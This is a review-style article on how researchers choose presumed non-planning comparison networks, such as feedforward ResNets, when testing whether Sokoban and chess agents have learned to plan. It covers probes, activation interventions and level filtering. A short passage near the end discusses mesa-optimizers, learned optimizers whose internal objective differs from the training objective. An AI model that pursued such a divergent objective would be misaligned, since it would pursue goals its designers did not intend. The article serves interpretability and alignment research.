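# Networks presumed not to plan, used as comparisons in tests for learned search

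## What a non-planning comparison network is meant to show

In research on learned planning, a comparison network is a neural network that researchers presume does not plan, and that they compare with a network they suspect does. Planning here means choosing an action by forming possible sequences of future actions and evaluating their predicted consequences. Most of the networks suspected of planning play games, such as chess or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Nobody programmed a planning procedure into them, but some show signs of having learned one. The comparison network may have a simpler design than the suspected network or use fewer passes of computation per move. It may also be a smaller or untrained copy of the suspected network, or that same network at an early point in its training.

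If network A shows some sign of planning and network B, which is presumed not to plan, does not, the comparison is meant to show that the sign marks planning. This inference requires that B really does not plan and that it otherwise resembles A in whatever affects the sign. The second condition is hard to meet, because a network that does not plan usually differs from one that does in other ways too. The sign might therefore appear only in A because of planning, capacity or performance. Capacity is what a network could compute given its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), its sequential depth (how many operations it can perform one after another) and its memory from one step to the next. Performance is a possible explanation because A may simply play better, and good play can produce the sign without planning.

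Suppose two networks steer a robot through mazes. Network A has twenty layers and solves 95% of the mazes, while network B has four layers and solves 60%. Before the robot moves, a researcher uses each network's internal state at the robot's square to predict which way the robot will turn at the third junction. The predictions are right 90% of the time for A and 55% for B. This gap could arise because A plans a route in advance and B decides at each junction, but it could also have other causes. If each layer passes information only between neighbouring squares, B's four layers can't carry information from a junction ten squares away to the robot's square, so B would fail this test however it used the information it had. Or A may almost always take the shortest route while B wanders. The maze would then largely determine A's third turn, and B's would be hard for anyone to predict.

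B may in fact plan, but only two junctions ahead. The test at the third junction would then separate long plans from short ones, but the researcher would report that it separates planners from non-planners. If the sign appeared in both networks, the result would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that B plans or that the sign has little to do with planning.

Matching two networks on one property does not remove their other differences. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) describes two Sokoban models with nearly identical solve rates, one with four layers of computation per step and one with two. The plan that researchers could decode from the four-layer model was more complete at first. The difference in depth could still explain that gap, although success rate cannot.

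### Networks and the tools for looking inside them

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture of a game board, into an output, such as a move, by passing numbers through a series of layers. The numbers these layers produce for a given input are the network's activations. A feedforward network passes them once from input to output and keeps none for the next move. A ResNet is a feedforward network with skip connections, which add a block's input back to its output. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations into the next round, so it can continue a computation it began at an earlier move. DRC(3,3), the Sokoban agent at the centre of this literature, is recurrent. DRC is short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, and the agent runs three recurrent layers three times per game step. A feedforward comparison network therefore differs from it by lacking memory between moves by design.

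Training changes a network's weights gradually, and researchers can save a copy, called a checkpoint, at any point. An early checkpoint is an attractive comparison because it has the same size and depth as the finished network, but it also plays worse.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations, to test whether they contain that information. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a DRC(3,3) agent to predict, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, or "never" if it wouldn't. Their simplest probe takes as input only the 32 activations for one square and has 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. As a check, they trained similar probes on the raw board, and these did far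 worse. They scored the probes by macro F1, which counts each of the five possible answers equally, because a probe that always answered "never" would be right about most squares and so score well on plain accuracy.

Probe results can mislead a comparison between networks in two ways. First, the correct labels come from each agent's own later behaviour, so probes on two different agents have different targets, and an erratic agent's targets are harder to predict. Second, a probe can only find what it was trained to find. Bush and colleagues also tested whether their agent stores its plan as a list of moves, using probes for its action one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on up to ten. These probes had 10,240 parameters each but only slightly outperformed the raw-board baseline, even though very small probes had decoded the same agent's square-by-square plans well. A researcher who had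 tested only for a list of moves might have classed the agent as a non-planner.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it, as Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. To show that, researchers need to change the activations and observe whether behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels (25 layouts, each in eight rotations and reflections) in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without intervention, it took the short path. They then added the direction in activation space that the probe associates with "never" at the squares of the short path, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. When they did this at the agent's third layer, it took the long path and solved the level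 in 98.8% of cases. With random directions of similar size, it did so in 27.8% of cases on average, with wide variation between runs. In a matching set of levels, where the intervention was meant to reroute a box, the success rates were 80.6% with the probe's directions and 4.1% with random ones.

Researchers can test for planning without looking inside a network by adding thinking steps, in which the agent receives the same position again and is prevented from acting. These steps give a recurrent network extra computation, while a feedforward network without memory repeats the same computation. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), who introduced the DRC design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, added up to ten thinking steps at the start of an episode. This raised the DRC's performance on medium-difficulty Sokoban levels by about 5% but did not improve a simpler recurrent network's.

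### Sokoban and its irreversible moves

Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls, floor, boxes and target squares. The player moves up, down, left or right, and moving into a box pushes it one square unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player cannot pull boxes. The player solves a level when every box is on a target. Most of the studies use Boxoban, a collection of computer-generated levels with four boxes, four targets and an open area of at most 8×8 squares. Its three difficulty sets are called unfiltered, medium and hard. Agents get about 120 steps per level.

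Because the player cannot pull boxes, many mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level is lost. Other mistakes are less obvious and lose the level later. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, their agent nudges one box a square to the right, and then, while pushing a second box towards its target, blocks a third from ever reaching its own. When given six thinking steps before it moves, the agent pushes the second box first and solves the level. Both openings look like progress if one considers only the current position, but they lead to different outcomes, which is why researchers treat the game as a test of planning.

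Sokoban is also hard in the formal sense. *SokoBench* (2026), a test of language models on the puzzle, repeats the standard result that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle. However, that result concerns levels of unlimited size. Taufeeque and colleagues ran an ordinary search program on Boxoban levels, and it found optimal solutions in between a few seconds and 15 minutes. Planning helps in Sokoban, but solving an eight-by-eight level does not prove that the solver planned.

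### What counts as planning

Whether B "does not plan" depends on the definition, and here the studies part ways.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They looked for an agent that generalises to new situations, learns from relatively little data, and makes good use of extra thinking time. To argue against a definition based on internal workings, they imagined a deep network that had learned to copy a planning program almost perfectly, and asked whether it should be ruled out because its internal workings were of the wrong kind. But generalisation and data efficiency are themselves measures of how well an agent performs, so under this definition good performance is part of planning and can't serve as a rival explanation in a comparison.

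Bush and colleagues thought behaviour alone could not show that an agent plans, since it might act like a planner by following complicated rules of thumb. They require that an agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. The agent need not contain an explicit model of the game, as long as it predicts consequences somehow. They have strong evidence for the first requirement from probes and for the last from interventions. Their evidence for evaluation is weaker because it depends on interpreting selected examples, in which the decoded plan first follows a route that cannot work and then changes to one that can, as if the agent had evaluated the first.

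Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one, which the other two definitions do not do. They defined a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network represents a plan causally if a simple probe can extract it and changing the activations changes the actions to match. To count as searching, the network must generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the best. They found a causally represented plan in their own DRC(3,3) but concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They had looked for a value attached to each competing plan and found none. The amount of thinking a level required also did not correlate with the number of positions that a conventional search program had to examine.

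Research on chess has a similar division. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without the hand-written search program that normally calls the network many times per move. They claim that the network looks ahead, meaning that it represents future moves and relies on them in choosing the present one. They followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes both this work and the Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues as tied to one task and a fixed horizon. That description is fair for the Leela study, since its main probe predicts the move two turns ahead. It fits the Sokoban probes less well, because their labels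 run to the end of the episode.

Three of the definitions can be ordered from weakest to strongest. Look-ahead requires only that a network use an internal representation of future moves to choose the present one, whether or not it compares alternatives. Planning adds the evaluation of predicted consequences. Search is planning that generates several candidates, compares them and selects one. The behavioural definition is outside this order, since a network can meet it without meeting the others, or meet the others without meeting it. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet from which a probe could read future box moves about as well as from their DRC(3,3). But the ResNet can't benefit from thinking steps, because it keeps nothing from one step to the next. The behavioural definition therefore gives some support for using the ResNet as the non-planning B, but the probe result is a problem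 for that choice.

The DRC(3,3) shows that the verdict on whether a network searches can change substantially while its weights stay the same. In 2025, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, a team that overlapped with the earlier one, traced the same trained network's method through its weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that it extends paths forward from boxes and backward from targets, and prunes paths that run into obstacles. Where two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. When the team cut the connections responsible for this in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. The method comes close to the search that the 2024 study had failed to find. How close depends on how strictly one defines "evaluate", since the network tends to prefer a shorter path because it links box and target sooner,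 and does not seem to compute and compare lengths. Either way, the failure to find search in 2024 reflected the methods used as much as the network. The same caution applies to any comparison network labeled non-planning because nobody had found a plan in it.

The stronger definitions matter particularly to alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective represented within it. If training produces such a system, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, it may optimize where nobody intended it to, and its objective may differ from the one it was trained on. Behaviour alone cannot establish whether a system is an optimizer, since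 a bottle cap keeps water in without optimizing anything. Taufeeque and colleagues present their Sokoban network as a harmless working example of a mesa-optimizer. Training penalised the network for every step, but the activations that act as its estimate of a path's worth do not account for the path's length.

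## Recurrent and feedforward agents compared in Sokoban, 2019

Guez and colleagues first compared recurrent with feedforward agents in Sokoban in the 2019 study that introduced the DRC. Researchers who wanted a network to plan had usually built the structure of a planning algorithm into it, for example by shaping the network like a search tree. Guez and colleagues suspected that this was unnecessary. They built a high-capacity network from standard components and trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. Their agent was model-free, meaning that they gave it no model of the game's rules and did not train it to predict what a move would do. They then compared it with ordinary feedforward networks and with networks built to plan.

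### How the DRC computes a move

At each game step t, the agent receives a picture of the board. A small convolutional network, the encoder, turns the picture into a grid, i_t, with 32 numbers for each of the 10×10 squares. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so each output depends only on nearby inputs.

The grid then goes to a stack of D ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a common recurrent layer with a memory and "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that control what the memory keeps and what it takes in. An ordinary LSTM stores its memory as one flat list. A ConvLSTM stores it as a grid, here with 32 memory values for each square of the board, and updates each square from the 3×3 block around it:

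new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

output = output gate × tanh(new memory)

The tanh function maps its input to a value between −1 and 1. The layer computes the gates and the new content from the encoded picture, its own previous output and the output of the layer below. If a square's forget gate is near 1 and its input gate is near 0, the square keeps its stored content.

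Now write f for one run through all D layers, and s for the memories and outputs of all the layers together. In a DRC(3,3), the update for one game step is

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Each f is one internal tick. The three layers have different weights, but each layer uses the same weights at every tick, so the agent runs nine layers in sequence per game step with only three layers' worth of weights. The top layer's output also feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick. Each game step starts from the state left by the last tick of the previous one, so after ten game steps the agent has had 30 ticks to continue one computation.

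Because each layer processes only a 3×3 block around each square, information would normally travel one square each time a layer runs. To speed this up, Guez and colleagues added a shortcut called pool-and-inject. It takes the mean and maximum of each layer's outputs over the whole board, mixes them using learned weights, and copies the result to every square as an extra input at the next tick. A square can then receive information that a feature is present somewhere on the board, but not where it is. Without the shortcut, the agent learned more slowly at first but eventually performed just as well. Replacing the ConvLSTM with a simpler gated layer, which had half as many parameters and no separate memory cell, also reduced performance very little.

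After the last tick, a small fully connected network takes the top layer's output and the encoded picture as input. It produces a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

### The scores

The team trained seven kinds of network on unfiltered Sokoban levels and tested them on unseen levels. The two feedforward networks were a large ResNet, which was the best of several designs the team tried, and a convolutional network without skip connections. Another network, the flat LSTM, had three layers and three ticks like the DRC(3,3), but it first compressed the board into 200 numbers.

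Three more agents had planning built in. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) introduced I2A, which learns a model of the game, simulates what would follow each possible move, and passes these simulations to the network that chooses the move. ATreeC expands a tree of imagined future states inside the network, in this case two or three moves deep. A value iteration network imitates a standard planning algorithm that repeatedly updates the value of each location from the values of its neighbours.

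| Network | Type | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | recurrent, spatial memory | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | feedforward | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | feedforward | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | built to plan | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | recurrent, no spatial memory | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | built to plan | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | built to plan | 12% | 56% |

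The DRC(3,3) leads the ResNet by 66 points early on and by three at the end. The final gap is still meaningful, since the ResNet fails four times as often, but the two differ mostly in how fast they learn. The same was true in Boxworld, a puzzle about collecting keys in the right order. After 200 million steps the DRC had solved about 80% of levels and the best ResNet about 50%, but several methods eventually solved nearly all levels.

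The team ran a smaller comparison in Gridworld, where the agent must find its way around obstacles on a 32×32 grid. They described the convolutional network used there as similar to the DRC in weight and computational capacity.

| Network | Solved after 1 million steps | Solved after 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 30% | 99% |
| Value iteration network | 80% | 97% |
| Convolutional network | 3% | 90% |

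Size can't easily explain the difference between 99% and 90%. But only the DRC has memory between game steps, and memory is also part of capacity, so the networks are only partly matched.

### Success rate does not order networks by planning

The Sokoban scores don't show which networks plan unless we already know how well each one uses its architecture. The DRC solves more levels than the ResNet, but if that were evidence that the DRC plans and the ResNet doesn't, the same reasoning would make the ResNet more of a planner than I2A, which simulates 15 steps ahead before it moves, and the plain convolutional network more of a planner than ATreeC. That may be true, since a network with planning machinery may not learn to use it well. Weber and colleagues deliberately designed I2A so that it could learn to ignore its own simulations.

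The value iteration network beat the convolutional network in Gridworld at both points in training, but finished 36 points behind it in Sokoban. Its design suits Gridworld, where the problem is to move one thing through a fixed map. In Sokoban the boxes move as well, and the team had to add an encoder and a learned attention mechanism before it could use the network. The value iteration network was also much smaller, with about 63,000 parameters in Sokoban according to the published counts, against roughly two million each for the DRC(3,3) and the plain convolutional network. However, Taufeeque and colleagues later learned from the 2019 team that some of the published counts were typographical errors.

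Poor tuning is a less likely explanation for the low scores, at least for two of the three networks. The team tried 102 combinations of settings for the value iteration network in Sokoban and also searched over settings for ATreeC. They averaged the five best runs for each, whereas the DRC's curve averages five repeats of a single setting.

Weber and colleagues reported in 2017 that I2A solved 85% of Sokoban levels, compared with under 60% for a convolutional network with three convolutional layers and 70% for a wider version of that network. With simulations of 15 steps, I2A solved over 90%. In the 2019 table the order is reversed. Guez and colleagues attributed I2A's lower score to two changes: they trained on a fixed set of levels instead of an endless supply of new ones, and they trained I2A's model of the game alongside the agent instead of beforehand. But even I2A's original score would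 only have brought it roughly level with the deeper convolutional network of 2019, so its large lead in 2017 had depended on comparison with a weak feedforward network.

The 2017 team also ran a better comparison, replacing I2A's model of the game with a "copy model" that returned the current picture, whatever the move. This agent had the same architecture, number of trainable parameters and number of simulated steps as I2A, but its simulations contained no information about the future. It did far worse. This is much stronger evidence that I2A's success depended on its predictions than any comparison with a differently built network could provide. No comparison this clean is available for the DRC, because it was built without a separate model that could be removed.

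The flat LSTM has memory between steps and runs three ticks per step, yet it finished 22 points below the ResNet. This is evidence against the simpler reading that recurrence is what lets a network plan. The 2019 team concluded that recurrence was not enough by itself, and that capacity, repeated computation and a memory laid out like the board all contributed. That seems right, but it means that the gap between the DRC(3,3) and any network it was compared with combines several effects, which the table does not separate.

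### Could a feedforward network do the same thing in one pass?

Guez and colleagues conceded that deep feedforward models "should support iterative procedures within a single time-step" and could perhaps match the recurrent ones. In support, they cited *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017), a study of ResNets that classify images.

Its argument starts from the skip connection. Block i of a ResNet takes a representation h_i and adds a change F_i to it:

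h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)

Let L be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the changes are small, the final loss is approximately the loss one would get by stopping at block i, plus one term for each later block j:

L(h_final) ≈ L(h_i) + Σ F_j(h_j) · ∂L/∂h_j

Training can lower this sum by making each term negative. A term is negative when the block's change points against the gradient, in a direction that reduces the error. Each block would then slightly improve the current answer. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured these directions in four networks and found that they did point against the gradient on average, most clearly in the later blocks. In two of the networks, removing the first block ruined accuracy, while removing most of the later ones had little effect.

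A ResNet can refine an answer step by step in a single pass, but refining an image label is very different from evaluating a sequence of pushes. The study suggests only that the architecture does not rule out such evaluation, and gives no reason to think that the Sokoban ResNet did it. Each block of a ResNet also has its own weights, so the network would have to learn every round of a repeated procedure separately, whereas the DRC learns the procedure once and reuses it. This could explain much of the ResNet's slow start even if both networks ended up computing something similar.

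The 2019 team replied that their ResNets did not do as well in practice as the best recurrent agents, and that a ResNet cannot store a half-finished plan for the next game step. The first reply is again about performance. The second is true, but it rules out only plans that take several game steps to form. A ResNet may still work out a whole plan afresh at every step. Later researchers decoded future box moves from a ResNet, which suggests that it does something like this.

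More recent work fits the idea that depth can partly substitute for memory. In the Sokoban experiments of *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, recurrent models did best with two to four layers, while models without recurrence kept improving with more layers but were still worse in every setting. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer that applies one block of layers repeatedly with an ordinary transformer that has 16 times as many parameters. The repeating network solved roughly twice as many unfiltered Sokoban levels, which is good evidence that reusing layers helps for reasons other than parameter count. However, the ordinary transformer was not a strong feedforward baseline, since it can't have solved much more than 50% of the levels, far below what the 2019 ResNet managed on the same kind of level.

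### The case for judging by behaviour

Guez and colleagues used performance as evidence of planning because they thought that what matters is its effect, foresight. The usual definitions instead emphasise the mechanism, explicit look-ahead, by requiring an agent to consult a model of its environment. Their tests measured generalisation and data efficiency, which planning is supposed to improve. A network that only maps positions to values should struggle when there are astronomically many positions, while a planner can work out the value of a new one when it meets it. A planner should also need less experience, since the rules of chess are much easier to learn than the value of every chess position.

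These expectations are sensible, but they aren't unique to planners. The team tested a DRC(3,3) trained on levels with four boxes on levels with seven, and its success rate fell by only 3.5 points. They contrasted this with I2A, which had lost 34 points in the same kind of test, falling from 87% to 53%. But Weber and colleagues had also tested their plain convolutional network, which lost 37 points, falling from 60% to 23%. I2A kept about three fifths of its success rate and the plain network about two fifths. Still, I2A, which certainly simulated the future, performed much more like the feedforward network than like the DRC. Looking ahead therefore doesn't by itself explain why the DRC generalises so well.

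The 2019 study also reports no behavioural test results for the ResNet, the most interesting comparison. For the tests with small training sets and with extra boxes, it gives results for DRCs of different sizes. The thinking-step test can't apply to a network without memory, such as the ResNet. The contrast between the DRC and the ResNet therefore rests on success rate and speed of learning.

### Who chose the levels?

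The puzzles come from *boxoban levels* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2018), which contains about a million unfiltered levels, 500,000 medium ones and 3,332 hard ones. Weber and colleagues described the program that generated the unfiltered levels. It carves out a room by a random walk, places the boxes on their targets, and plays the game backwards, pulling the boxes away, so every level has a solution. Of the positions it reaches, it picks the one with the highest score, which is the total distance the boxes have moved multiplied by the number of times the player switched boxes.

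For the medium levels, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1), with one layer and one tick, and reset its memory at every game step. They generated new levels and kept those that this agent failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard levels, they trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%. They then took a separate batch of medium levels and kept the first 3,332 that the DRC(3,3) also failed to solve in ten attempts, so every hard level is one that both agents failed.

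The agent used to select the medium levels is in effect a feedforward network. With the old memory always zero, the forget gate has nothing to act on, and with a single tick, nothing is repeated. The picture passes through the encoder, one gated layer and the final fully connected network, which outputs a move. Yet this agent solved around 95% of unfiltered levels, about as many as the ResNet. That leaves only about four percentage points in which memory or repeated ticks could make a visible difference on the unfiltered set, so it is understandable that later researchers turned to the medium and hard sets.

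Those sets put some networks at a disadvantage. Two agents that each solve 95% of unfiltered levels could score very differently on the medium set. If agent A fails on exactly the levels that the selecting agent failed on, and agent B fails on a random 5%, A would solve none of the medium set and B would solve 95%. Real networks will fall somewhere in between, but the more a network's mistakes resemble those of the selecting agent, the lower it will score.

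Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 language models in turn to filter easy examples out of four test sets. Every model did worse on the filtered sets, but a model usually fell several places in the ranking when the filter was based on the same pretrained model as itself, and none ever rose. Those pairs started from the same weights. Two Sokoban agents trained from scratch share at most an architecture, so one would expect a weaker effect.

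The evidence from Sokoban suggests that filtering levels creates only a small bias against feedforward networks in general. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained both architectures, the DRC(3,3) led the ResNet after a billion steps by about four points on unfiltered levels and by about 20 on medium ones. But removing levels that nearly every agent solves will widen any gap, even if the filter favours neither architecture. When the same team plotted success on easier levels against success on harder ones for many checkpoints, ResNets and DRCs that did equally well on the easier levels did about equally well on the harder ones. The slight exception was the DRC(1,1), the architecture used to select the medium levels, which did worse on harder levels than its other scores would suggest. One would expect this from the language results, but the filter may not be the cause, because that team's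 DRC(1,1) also trained unstably and did not reproduce the 2019 learning curve.

The filter doesn't establish why a level is difficult. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the hard levels as ones that greedy play can't solve and that therefore need long-term plans. This may be true of most of them, but the selection guarantees only that two particular agents failed ten times each. An agent can fail because a route is too long for its layers to trace or because the layout is unlike anything in its training. A network that does better on these levels might be planning further ahead, or it might just have more capacity for following long corridors. For testing the DRC(3,3), the hard set has one advantage over the medium set. The final filter used an agent with the same architecture, so any bias should count against the suspected planner.

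## Plans found inside feedforward Sokoban agents

A ResNet is a sound comparison network for the DRC(3,3) only if it does not plan. Guez and colleagues did not look for plans in their ResNet. Two later teams that had decoded plans from a DRC(3,3) also trained ResNets and probed them the same way. Both found that the ResNet's activations predict where it will push boxes later in the level.

### What the DRC(3,3) showed

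Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the direction in which the agent will next push a box off each square. They also trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't. Drawn as arrows across the whole board, these predictions trace the routes of the boxes and the agent. The box arrows alone are not a complete plan, because they don't show the order in which the agent will move the boxes or how it will walk from one to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues noted the same limitation in their own similar probes.

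Bush and colleagues' scores for each answer average to a macro F1 of about 0.93 for box pushes at the DRC's second layer, and 0.85 for the agent's steps at its third. Probes that received only the raw contents of the same square averaged 0.25 and 0.23. This baseline is very weak because the contents of one square carry almost no information about direction. When every probe received a 3×3 block of squares, the raw-board scores doubled to 0.52 and 0.46, while the DRC's rose only slightly, to 0.95 and 0.90. The DRC therefore seems to keep the plan for each square at that square, so the probe does not have to compute it from the visible board. But any network that gathers information about the surrounding walls, boxes and targets into each square would probably beat the raw-board baseline, even without planning.

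The steering experiments, in the levels with a short route and a long one, are stronger evidence. Comparing all three layers helps in judging them:

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe's directions | Agent's route: random directions | Box's route: probe's directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
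| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box result at the third layer is more convincing than the result for the agent's route, even though its success rate is lower, because random directions almost never produced it. For the agent's route, the random results had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points, so some random directions must have rerouted the agent quite often. Disturbing the squares of the short path may be enough to turn the agent away from it. This explanation fits another experiment, in which the team stopped marking the short route as "never" and marked only the start of the long one. Success fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's.

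Bush and colleagues also steered the agent towards better play. They built 200 levels in which the obvious first push, onto a target right next to the box, blocks a corridor the agent needs to enter. Without thinking steps, the agent solved none of them. Some interventions that added the direction for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. Disturbance alone is less likely to explain this result, because the agent still had to finish the level correctly.

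### A ResNet with 24 blocks

Bush and colleagues then applied their method to a feedforward agent, which they trained for 250 million game steps, the same number as their DRC. The agent has 24 residual blocks of two convolutions each, so it runs 48 convolutions in sequence before each move. The blocks keep the board at full size, with 32 numbers per square, so the team could probe the same square after each one and follow how its numbers changed.

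The accuracy of the single-square probes rose across blocks and then fell, peaking at about block 10 for box pushes and about block 16 for the agent's steps. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first computes how to move the boxes and then how the agent must move to push them. This order makes sense in Sokoban because the agent's route depends on which side of a box it has to push from.

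If the filters are 3×3, as in the DRC, the time information takes to arrive from distant squares can't fully explain why the probes improve. Information could cross the eight-square board in four blocks, but the box probes kept improving for about six more, so the network must have been doing something more with the information. The later decline is not evidence against planning, because the last blocks only need to pass on the next move and can discard the rest of the route.

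The team also repeated the steering experiments after each block. They had to multiply the probe's directions by four, unlike in the main DRC experiments, so the two agents' success rates are not directly comparable. Interventions on both kinds of route were very successful at the first block, even though the probes were more accurate at later ones. At later blocks, interventions on the agent's route worked better than those on the box's route, which fits the order in which the probes' accuracy peaked.

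Bush and colleagues explain the success at the first block by proposing that the network forms a rough plan there and refines it afterwards, so an early change carries through. A simpler explanation is that the probe's direction for "never" may largely mean "wall" at that block. The agent can never step onto a wall, so every wall square in the probe's training data has the label "never", and after a single block the activations are probably still close to the picture of the board. Adding this direction to the short route, at four times its usual strength, could have much the same effect as drawing a wall there. Any competent agent would then take the long route, whether it planned or not. The comparison with random directions does not rule this out, because a random direction would not resemble a wall.

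To see whether the network revises its plans, the team decoded the box routes after each of the first ten blocks, at the first step of four levels. By the tenth block, the decoded plan would have solved two of the levels. In one of these, the plan after the first block sent both left-hand boxes to the same target, which was the only one the upper box could reach. In later blocks, the plan sent the lower box to a target further away. In one of the failures, the plan dropped a box's impossible route to the nearest target but still didn't solve the level.

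These revisions look like evaluation and resemble those in the DRC. However, four levels are very few, and the changes could also come from a network that refines its prediction for each square as more information arrives, without ever evaluating a whole route. Bush and colleagues describe the ResNet results as preliminary in both the paper and their conference slides. They also report no success rate for the ResNet, so it is unclear how well it plays compared with the DRC.

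### A second ResNet, probed but not steered

The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained follows the 2019 design more closely. It has nine blocks with three convolutions each and 3.07 million parameters, more than twice the 1.29 million of their DRC(3,3), the agent it is compared with. After two billion game steps, it solved 97.9% of unfiltered levels, nearly as many as the DRC's 99.3%, and 59.4% of medium ones, compared with the DRC's 76.6%.

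A probe for the direction of future box moves reached an F1 of 84.5% on this ResNet, close to the 86.4% for the DRC. (The team calculated F1 by pooling all the answers, so these figures are not comparable with the macro F1 scores of Bush and colleagues.) The scores are close partly because the two probes were set up differently. The ResNet's probe received 1,024 activations for each square, drawn from all nine blocks, while the DRC's received 192. The team also tested the ResNet's probe on medium levels and the DRC's on hard ones. The best probe trained on a single ResNet layer reached only 63.9%.

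Taufeeque and colleagues infer that different layers compute different parts of the plan. If so, no single layer holds the whole plan in a form that a simple probe can read. The 84.5% measures what a probe can read from all the layers together, which may be more than the network has available when it chooses a move. Even so, the combined probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy, compared with more than 90% for the DRC. The ResNet's activations therefore contain information about moves far in the future.

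The team had reported three main findings about the DRC: it represents a plan that guides its actions, the plan improves with more computation, and the agent sometimes walks in circles before committing itself, apparently to gain time. They concluded that only the first also holds for the ResNet. Its decoded plan does not improve from one game step to the next, and it does not pace to gain time. Both absences follow from its lack of memory, so they show only that it does not plan across game steps, which nobody had expected it to do. The ResNet may still refine its plan within a single pass, since the separate-layer probes improved over the first few layers.

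More important is an experiment that the team does not report. Their introduction describes the ResNet as having a causal plan representation, but the appendix on the ResNet contains only probe scores and no interventions. The team's own results for the DRC show how little a probe score implies about causal effect:

| What the probe predicts in the DRC(3,3) | F1 | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
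|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Causal effect here means the share of cases in which the agent's action changed to match after researchers edited its activations. For the best-case figure, they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked without an obvious deadlock. The probe for the next box had an F1 of 74.2%, but using it to edit the activations changed the action in only about one case in 18. An F1 of 84.5% on the ResNet is therefore compatible with a large causal effect or almost none.

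Taufeeque and colleagues also conclude that the ResNet is worse at constructing correct plans, based on its lower success on medium and hard levels. This assumes that the ResNet solves levels by planning and fails them by planning badly. A network that relied on rules of thumb would also do worse on levels that other agents had failed.

### A planner in the control group, or a sign that doesn't require planning?

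The two ResNet results have two possible explanations, and both cause problems for the comparison. If ResNets plan, then a ResNet and a DRC are two planners that differ in depth and memory, so the gap in their success rates doesn't measure what planning contributes. If ResNets don't plan, high probe scores are weaker evidence of planning in the DRC too, and the evidence that the DRC plans has to come mainly from the interventions.

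The second explanation could be true if a good description of the current board makes future actions easy to predict. In Sokoban, the layout of walls, boxes and targets largely determines how a competent agent will play. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) proposed that the activations of a non-planning agent may be no more than "a more compact representation of the state". The paper's authors expected such activations to be less informative about future actions than a planner's, but still of some use. A high probe score could then come from a planner or from a non-planner that represents the board very well.

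Their classification of agents does not settle which kind a ResNet is. They distinguish agents that plan with an explicit model, agents that have no such model but still behave like planners, and agents that do neither. They say that non-planning agents, which include most model-free learning methods, typically perform poorly in domains that call for planning. The Sokoban ResNet's training method puts it among the non-planners, but the same is true of the DRC. The ResNet's success in Sokoban suggests that it does not belong there, but classifying it on that basis would again use performance as the test of planning.

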